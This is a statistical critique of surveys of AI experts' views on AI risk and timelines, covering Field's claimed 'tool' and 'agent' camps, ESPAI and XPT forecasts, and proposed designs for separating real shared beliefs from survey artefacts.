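Field claims that AI experts form two camps. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The list also included around 100 PhD students and roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts who met the criteria. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the study. About 10% of those emailed responded.

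Of those who stated their career, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry, 9% were safety researchers and 8% had other careers. These percentages fit 86 answers, not 111. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so the averages probably come from seven people.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used the language model Claude to extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the nine most popular objections into the statements. Five of the statements define the two camps.

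| Statement | Camp that agrees | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | Tool | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
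| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field reports no algorithm for sorting the respondents into groups and no test of how many groups there are. The evidence for the two camps is a network diagram in which each point is a statement, and a line joins two statements if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The clusters are therefore made up of statements, and they show which opinions go together but not whether people fall into two groups.

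The lines are unlikely to be due to chance, because with 111 people a correlation of 0.25 would arise that way less than 1% of the time. But several other things could produce the same pattern even if there weren't two camps.

The mix of people Field recruited could explain part of the network. Safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than the others with the statements that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. From the group averages, we estimate that differences between professions add about 0.14 to the correlation between these two statements, over half of what is needed to draw a line between them. The contribution is smaller for other pairs, about 0.08 for "tools" and "overstated" and 0.02 for the two agent statements. So the recruitment mix may have pushed a pair or two over the threshold, but it can't explain the whole network.

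The direction of the wording is a bigger problem. Agreeing with any of the three tool statements expresses less worry, while agreeing with either of the agent statements expresses more. Taken literally, Field's rule draws lines only for positive correlations. In that case, the statements would form two clusters even if people differed only on a single scale from relaxed to alarmed, because only statements worded in the same direction would correlate positively.

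Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which can hide the link between oppositely worded statements even if strong negative correlations also get lines. Suppose worry accounts for 20% of the variance in each answer and this habit for another 10%. Two statements worded in the same direction then have a correlation of 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, while two worded in opposite directions have a correlation of −0.20 + 0.10 = −0.10. If the cutoff for drawing a line is a correlation between 0.10 and 0.30 in absolute value, only the first pair gets one.

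The overall percentages suggest that the two camps overlap. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern, but the overlap fits poorly with a division into two opposed world views.

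The answers aren't very polarised either. The standard deviations for the five statements in the table range from 1.03 to 1.32. The standard deviation would be 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if they had used all five options equally. The respondents therefore don't form two extreme camps, though they could still form two moderate ones.

We can test for moderate camps by averaging each person's answers and plotting a histogram of the averages. Suppose the correlations between the five statements are all 0.30 after reversing the two agent statements. Two equal camps that differed by 1.3 standard deviations on every statement would produce these correlations, but so would one continuous scale. In either case, no single statement would show two humps. Averaging the five answers cancels out much of the variation within the camps, leaving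 them 2.9 standard deviations apart. The histogram would then have two humps if there are two camps, and one if there is a continuous scale.

Respondents each read one of four short articles, and none of the articles changed their views much. Field takes this as support for robust and distinct world views, but people whose views fall along a continuous scale can be just as hard to persuade.

The study does show that opinions about how controllable AI is and how serious the risk is are correlated. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek similar things, such as self-preservation) were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. That correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variance.

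The survey has little data on timelines. Its closest item to a forecast is the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", with which 42% agreed. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 and is already worried would disagree, as would someone who expects it in 2030 and isn't worried. Because the statement combines a date with a level of worry, some of its correlation with other worries comes from its wording.

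### Raw percentages or logarithms

Researchers can get different groups from the same answers by changing the scale. Among people in the XPT who gave an answer above zero, forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from just under one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th.

Suppose five people put the risk at 0.0001%, 0.001%, 1%, 5% and 35%. In raw percentages, k-means with two groups puts the first four together and leaves the last person alone. On a log scale, it puts the first two in one group and the other three in the other. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the person who said 1% is grouped with the sceptics or with the most worried person.

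Both scales are valid. The gap between 1% and one in a million matters a lot to someone deciding whether to take the risk seriously, but hardly affects the average risk estimate. If the answers split into two camps on only one scale, the researcher should say so.

Zero has no logarithm, and seven of the 163 XPT forecasts were exactly zero, so an analyst using a log scale has to drop them or replace them with a small number. If the analyst replaced them with one in a quadrillion, k-means would probably separate these seven people from almost everyone else. The distance between the groups would then depend on the number the analyst chose.

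Round numbers also create clusters. In Adamczewski's tables of raw ESPAI answers, eight of the nine percentiles listed for people who gave FAOL dates in years are multiples of ten. Someone who thinks the risk is about 7% will probably write 5% or 10%, which leaves a gap in the data that doesn't exist in people's opinions. Some clustering methods fit a bell curve to each group, and these can fit a very narrow curve to the people who wrote exactly 5%.

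### What happens to "never"

ESPAI's coding of "never" as 100 million years is harmless for the pooled forecast, which depends only on the probability that a milestone is reached by each year. A respondent who says the probability will never reach 50% contributes a low probability for 2100 whether "never" is coded as 10,000 years or 100 million.

An ordinary correlation uses the raw number of years, with "never" coded as 100 million. The mean of 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL implies that only about three of the nearly 400 people who gave years had answered "never". Everyone else's answers are practically identical compared with 100 million, so the correlation depends almost entirely on those three people. If their risk estimates averaged one standard deviation above or below everyone else's, r would have a magnitude of about 0.09, and its sign would depend on the direction of the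 difference. Whether the correlation among the others was 0 or 0.5 would make almost no difference.

Taking logarithms helps, but the three answers would still be about 14 standard deviations from the average. If the people who gave them had average risk estimates, including them would lower a correlation of 0.5 among the others to about 0.31. A rank correlation avoids the problem because it ranks "never" last.

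The coding of "never" also differed between surveys. In 2022, Grace and colleagues replaced it with the largest number any other respondent had given. Anyone who combines the raw data from both years should recode these answers first.

### Curves, averages and a false divide

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers shows that the choice of curve also matters. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

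Replacing these curves with more flexible ones that match every answer barely changed the pooled forecast, but it could matter more for individuals. When people gave years for fixed probabilities, the worst errors in Adamczewski's examples were always at the 10% or 90% answer. In that format, the fitted 50% year is therefore a fairly safe timeline estimate, but the raw answer is better for the 10% year.

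The method of averaging had a much larger effect. With the original method, which takes the mean of everyone's probabilities, the pooled chance reaches 80% in 2110 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in 2843 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski combined the two questions and used the median probability instead, which gave 2103, earlier than either date. A minority who think full automation is centuries away can hold the mean below 80% for a very long time, but they hardly move the median. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. The choice between mean and median doesn't affect a correlation between individuals, but it could greatly change the apparent gap between two groups' timelines.

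The plots of probabilities for full automation of labor (FAOL) for 2080 and 2100 show two clusters, one near zero and one near one. Adamczewski took them as a sign that opinion was "extremely polarised". The answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) never split so clearly.

A single bell curve of dates could produce both results. Suppose people's 50% dates follow a bell curve on a log scale, and so does each person's uncertainty about when the milestone will arrive. For a year near the typical date, the shape of the plot depends on which curve is wider. If the curve of people's 50% dates is wider, most people will be nearly sure that the milestone comes before that year or nearly sure that it comes after. Their probabilities then cluster near 0% and 100%, even though the dates have only one peak.

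We can estimate the two widths from the raw answers of people who gave years.

| | FAOL | HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Median years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 40, 70, 100 | 5, 20, 50 |
| Typical person's own uncertainty (standard deviation, natural log units) | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Disagreement between people (same units) | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| Predicted share of people below 10% or above 90% for a year near the typical date | 68% | 23% |

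If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 20% of people would be below 10% or above 90%. The HLMI prediction is close to that, while the FAOL prediction has two large clusters. The calculation is rough because the medians at the three levels may come from different people, and combining the two answer formats could push the clusters further apart. But it reproduces the difference between the two questions without assuming separate groups of people. Plotting people's dates on a log scale is a better test for such groups than plotting their probabilities for a single year.

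## How can a study separate shared beliefs from survey artefacts?

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers to the 2023 ESPAI, so anyone can check whether AI researchers who expect advanced AI sooner also give higher estimates of its risks. Grace and colleagues report averages for both beliefs and compare groups, but they don't report how the two beliefs correlate. Heninger's quick look at three pairs of questions from 2022 seems to be the closest published attempt at this kind of analysis.

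A careful reanalysis could remove the effects of mixing different wordings, but addressing the problems caused by the fixed question order and by people not responding requires new data.

### Reanalysing ESPAI

An analyst has many correlations to choose from. The timeline question can concern HLMI or FAOL, it comes in two formats with three answers each, and there are four questions about extinction or something similarly bad. That makes 48 possible correlations. Even if timelines and risk were unrelated, two or three of these would probably be statistically significant, so the analyst should choose a method before looking at the data. A reasonable plan would be:

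1. Use the HLMI question, which more than twice as many people answered as the FAOL question.
2. Separate people by timeline format and extinction wording, which gives six combinations.
3. Take one raw answer from each person as the timeline estimate, without fitting a curve.
4. Rank the answers and calculate r within each combination.
5. Combine the six results.

In the years format, the natural choice for step 3 is the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI. In the probabilities format, the chance of HLMI within 40 years works better than the chance within 10 years, because ranks can't distinguish between people who gave the same answer. In Adamczewski's tables, at least 15% of people gave a 0% chance of HLMI within 10 years. For FAOL within 10 years, at least half of the answers were 0%.

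A rank correlation is an ordinary r calculated from each answer's place in the order. For the six imaginary respondents A to F, it is 0.67, almost the same as the ordinary r of 0.66. If F answers "never" and the analyst enters 100 million years, as ESPAI does, the ordinary r drops to 0.47 and would stay there even if A to E swapped dates with one another. The rank correlation is still 0.67, because F already had the latest date.

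Separating the wordings leaves each group small. In the years format, 875 people answered the HLMI question, and about a quarter of respondents saw the extinction question about losing control of AI. AI Impacts says that the random assignments were uncorrelated apart from the timeline format, so about 219 people should have answered both, though the number may be slightly lower because some people skipped questions. Grace and colleagues say in their preprint that the survey's flow diagram leaves out some of the randomisation, so an analyst should count the people in the data instead of relying on the diagram.

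The table shows the expected group sizes, with invented correlations to illustrate the last step.

| Extinction question | Years format: people | r (invented) | Probabilities format: people | r (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 438 | 0.20 | 419 | 0.26 |
| Inability to control AI | 219 | 0.15 | 210 | 0.18 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 217 | 0.30 | 208 | 0.33 |

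With 219 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.25 runs from 0.12 to 0.37. If the true correlation were 0.10, a sample of this size would produce a significant result only about 31% of the time.

To combine the six correlations, the analyst applies Fisher's transformation to each, averages the results with weights equal to the number of people behind each correlation minus three, and transforms the average back. With the invented figures, the combined correlation is 0.24, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.28. Keeping the wordings apart makes this estimate only slightly less precise, because subtracting three six times is like losing 18 people out of about 1,700.

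The invented correlations range from 0.15 to 0.33, but chance could easily produce differences this large, so they don't show that the 100-year deadline strengthens the link. The weighted sum of their squared differences from the average is 6.5. Chance alone would give about 5, and the sum would have to exceed 11.1 to be significant. The true correlations with and without the deadline would have to differ by about 0.17 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect.

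The question about "extremely bad" outcomes is a useful check because nearly everyone answered it and it sets no deadline that could create a correlation. About 850 of the people who gave HLMI dates in the years format answered it, which would narrow the interval around a correlation of 0.25 to 0.19–0.31. But most of these people also answered the extinction questions, so the analyst shouldn't average the result with the other six as if it came from a separate sample.

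Finally, the analyst could calculate r separately for each region where people studied. If r stayed about the same, it would not be mainly due to people who studied in Asia giving earlier dates and higher risks.

### Measuring each belief in two ways

If the reanalysis finds a clear positive correlation, it might still come partly from how people use numbers. Someone who tends to give large percentages may assign a high chance to both HLMI by 2045 and catastrophe without believing the two are related.

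The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect survey artefacts in 1959. Researchers measure each belief by at least two methods, then compare correlations within a method with correlations across methods. An AI survey could ask people for percentages and also ask which of two events is more likely, such as an AI catastrophe or rolling two sixes with a pair of dice (about 3%). With a series of such choices, researchers can narrow down a person's probability without asking for a number.

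Suppose 60% of the variance in every answer comes from the belief it measures, 20% from a habit tied to the method, and 20% from random error. The habits for the two methods are unrelated, and the true correlation between timelines and risk is 0.20.

| What we correlate | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| The same belief, measured by different methods | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Timelines and risk, measured by the same method | 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.20 | 0.32 |
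| Timelines and risk, measured by different methods | 0.60 × 0.20 | 0.12 |

Dividing the last figure by the first gives the true correlation, 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20. A study that used only percentages would find 0.32. Correcting that figure for random error would increase the overestimate, because the habit is stable and counts as reliable variance. The reliability would be 0.80, and the "corrected" correlation would be 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40, twice the true value.

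ESPAI contains a rough version of this comparison. Half of its respondents gave timelines in years and risks in percentages, while the other half gave both in percentages. If a habit of giving large percentages inflates the correlation between timelines and risks, r should be higher in the second group. A reanalysis that combined the three extinction wordings would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in r of about 0.14. However, a clear difference could also arise because one format is noisier than the other.

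### Asking the same people again

If people answer the same question twice and their beliefs haven't changed, the correlation between their two answers estimates the question's reliability. Researchers can then use the attenuation formula to correct the correlation between two different questions for random measurement error. If both questions have a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.42. With 219 respondents, the correction also widens the 95% confidence interval from 0.12–0.37 to 0.20–0.62.

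The difficulty is choosing how long to wait. After a day, people may remember what they wrote, and after a year, they may have changed their minds. A third round helps separate noise from real change. Suppose the answers correlate at 0.54 between neighbouring rounds and at 0.49 between the first round and the third. Random error weakens all of these correlations equally, but changes of mind accumulate over time. If each change is unrelated to earlier ones, the reliability is

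0.54 × 0.54 / 0.49 = 0.60

and the true beliefs correlate at 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90 from one round to the next.

With repeated rounds, researchers can also correlate people's timelines from one round with their risk estimates from another. An alarming article that someone read on the morning of the first survey would then affect only one of the two answers, unless its effect lasted. If the correlation is 0.35 within rounds and 0.25 across them, temporary influences or a wish to look consistent may explain much of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys the same people repeatedly in its LEAP panel, so it could make this comparison for any pair of questions it repeats.

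Researchers should randomise question order as well, although only the comparison across rounds can reveal an adjustment that is equally strong in both orders.

### Following up with people who didn't answer

Surveying the same respondents again provides no information about people who ignored the invitation. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. When studying a correlation, it is best to offer the higher payment to a random sample of those who didn't respond to the original offer.

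In the earlier example, 1,000 researchers had unrelated beliefs, but r was 0.25 among the 150 who answered because people who expected AI early and considered the risk high were three times as likely to take part. The 850 who did not answer include 175 people with both beliefs and 225 with each of the other three combinations. If the survey team picks 200 of the 850 at random and persuades all of them to answer, each represents 4.25 people. Adding their weighted answers to the original 150 gives about 250 people with each combination, and r returns to about 0.

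Some people would still refuse, and it isn't clear that more money would persuade many of them. A two-question survey might persuade more people than a larger payment for a 16-minute one. If 300 people accepted $300 each, the total would be $90,000, close to the roughly $100,000 that the original $50 rewards cost.

ESPAI's paid and unpaid pilot groups are too small for this purpose. At a 15% response rate, each would contain about 85 people who gave HLMI dates, and the two groups' correlations would have to differ by more than 0.4 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI Impacts also later offered the payment to the unpaid group.

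### How much selection would erase the result?

Without a follow-up, researchers can still report how strongly people's beliefs would have to affect their participation to produce the observed correlation even if those beliefs were unrelated in the population. Readers can then judge whether an effect that strong is plausible, though the calculation doesn't measure how much selection there was.

Suppose r is 0.25, and we divide the respondents at the median on each question. If the answers follow bell curves, then out of 1,000 respondents about 290 are early and high, 290 late and low, and 210 in each of the two mixed groups. To measure the link, we multiply the two matching groups and divide by the product of the mixed groups:

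(290 × 290) / (210 × 210) = 1.9

This ratio would be 1 if the halves were unrelated. If groups respond at different rates, the ratio is multiplied by those rates, combined in the same way. For response rates alone to explain the result, the early-and-high group would have to be 1.9 times as likely to answer as everyone else. A smaller difference would be enough if the late-and-low group also answered more often.

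| Observed r | Extra participation needed from the early-and-high group alone | Needed if both matching groups answer more often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.25 | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.40 | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.50 | 4.0 times | 2.0 times |

The largest differences in response rates between ESPAI's demographic groups were about 1.5-fold. If beliefs affected response rates by a similar amount, selection could fully explain a correlation (r) of 0.10 between two beliefs. It could explain an r of 0.25 only if people who hold both beliefs and people who hold neither were both over-represented. An r of 0.40 would be hard to explain by selection alone.

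### Asking for the risk at each date

All of these designs measure how two answers vary between people. *Conditional questions* instead ask the same person how high the risk would be if AI arrived in each of several periods. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the risk this century depends both on how likely superintelligence is to arrive this century and on how likely a catastrophe is afterwards. A conditional question isolates the second probability, which removes the deadline problem provided that the question sets no deadline for the catastrophe.

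In September 2022, *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) asked readers of two online forums to estimate the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. Each period received about 40 forecasts. Thirty-one people answered for all five, counting those who seem to have used two accounts as one person each.

| If AGI arrives... | Median risk among the 31 | elifland's own risk estimate | elifland's chance of AGI arriving then |
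|---|---|---|---|
| before 2025 | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| 2025–2030 | 75% | 60% | 8% |
| 2030–2040 | 63% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2060 | 46% | 50% | 25% |
| after 2060 | about 35% | 45% | 38% |

Of the 31 people, 30 gave a lower risk for the last period than for the first, and the other went from 25% to 45%. elifland thought more time would help mainly by allowing more technical safety work, but wasn't sure it would help governments and companies coordinate. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...*, a later version on a forecasting website, shows existential risk falling from 50% if AGI arrives before 2030 to 9.3% if it arrives in 2060–2099.

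The poll is weak evidence about people who didn't take part. Participants chose to take part, and their answers appeared next to their usernames. One reader asked what AGI meant in the poll, but nobody replied. One person said they had accidentally voted twice. Seeing five periods side by side may also have encouraged people to give five different answers.

Like LEAP's conditional forecasts, the fall from 85% to 35% doesn't measure the correlation between people's timelines and their risk estimates. The poll didn't ask when people expected AGI, so we can't tell whether those who expected it early gave higher risks. The 31 respondents' estimates for AGI arriving in 2030–2040 ranged from 3% to 92%, and differences that large could hide the effect of timing in an ordinary survey.

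A study could calculate each respondent's overall risk by asking both when they expect AGI and how dangerous they think it would be if it arrived in each period. elifland multiplied the risk for each period by the chance of AGI arriving then, and the products add up to an overall risk of about 50%. Combining the poll's median risks with elifland's timelines gives almost the same total, 49%. Combining them with much earlier timelines (1%, 49%, 30%, 15% and 5% for the five periods) gives 65%. Two people with these different timelines would therefore differ by 16 percentage points in overall risk, even if they both held the poll's median view of how dangerous AGI would be in each period.

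A survey could ask people how likely AGI is to arrive in each period and how great the risk would be if it arrived then. Researchers could then recalculate each person's overall risk estimate using the same arrival chances for everyone, and correlate the results with people's own timelines. If the correlation disappeared, people with early timelines would be giving higher risks because they expect AGI to arrive at a more dangerous time. If it remained, they would also see AGI as more dangerous than other people do, whenever it arrives.
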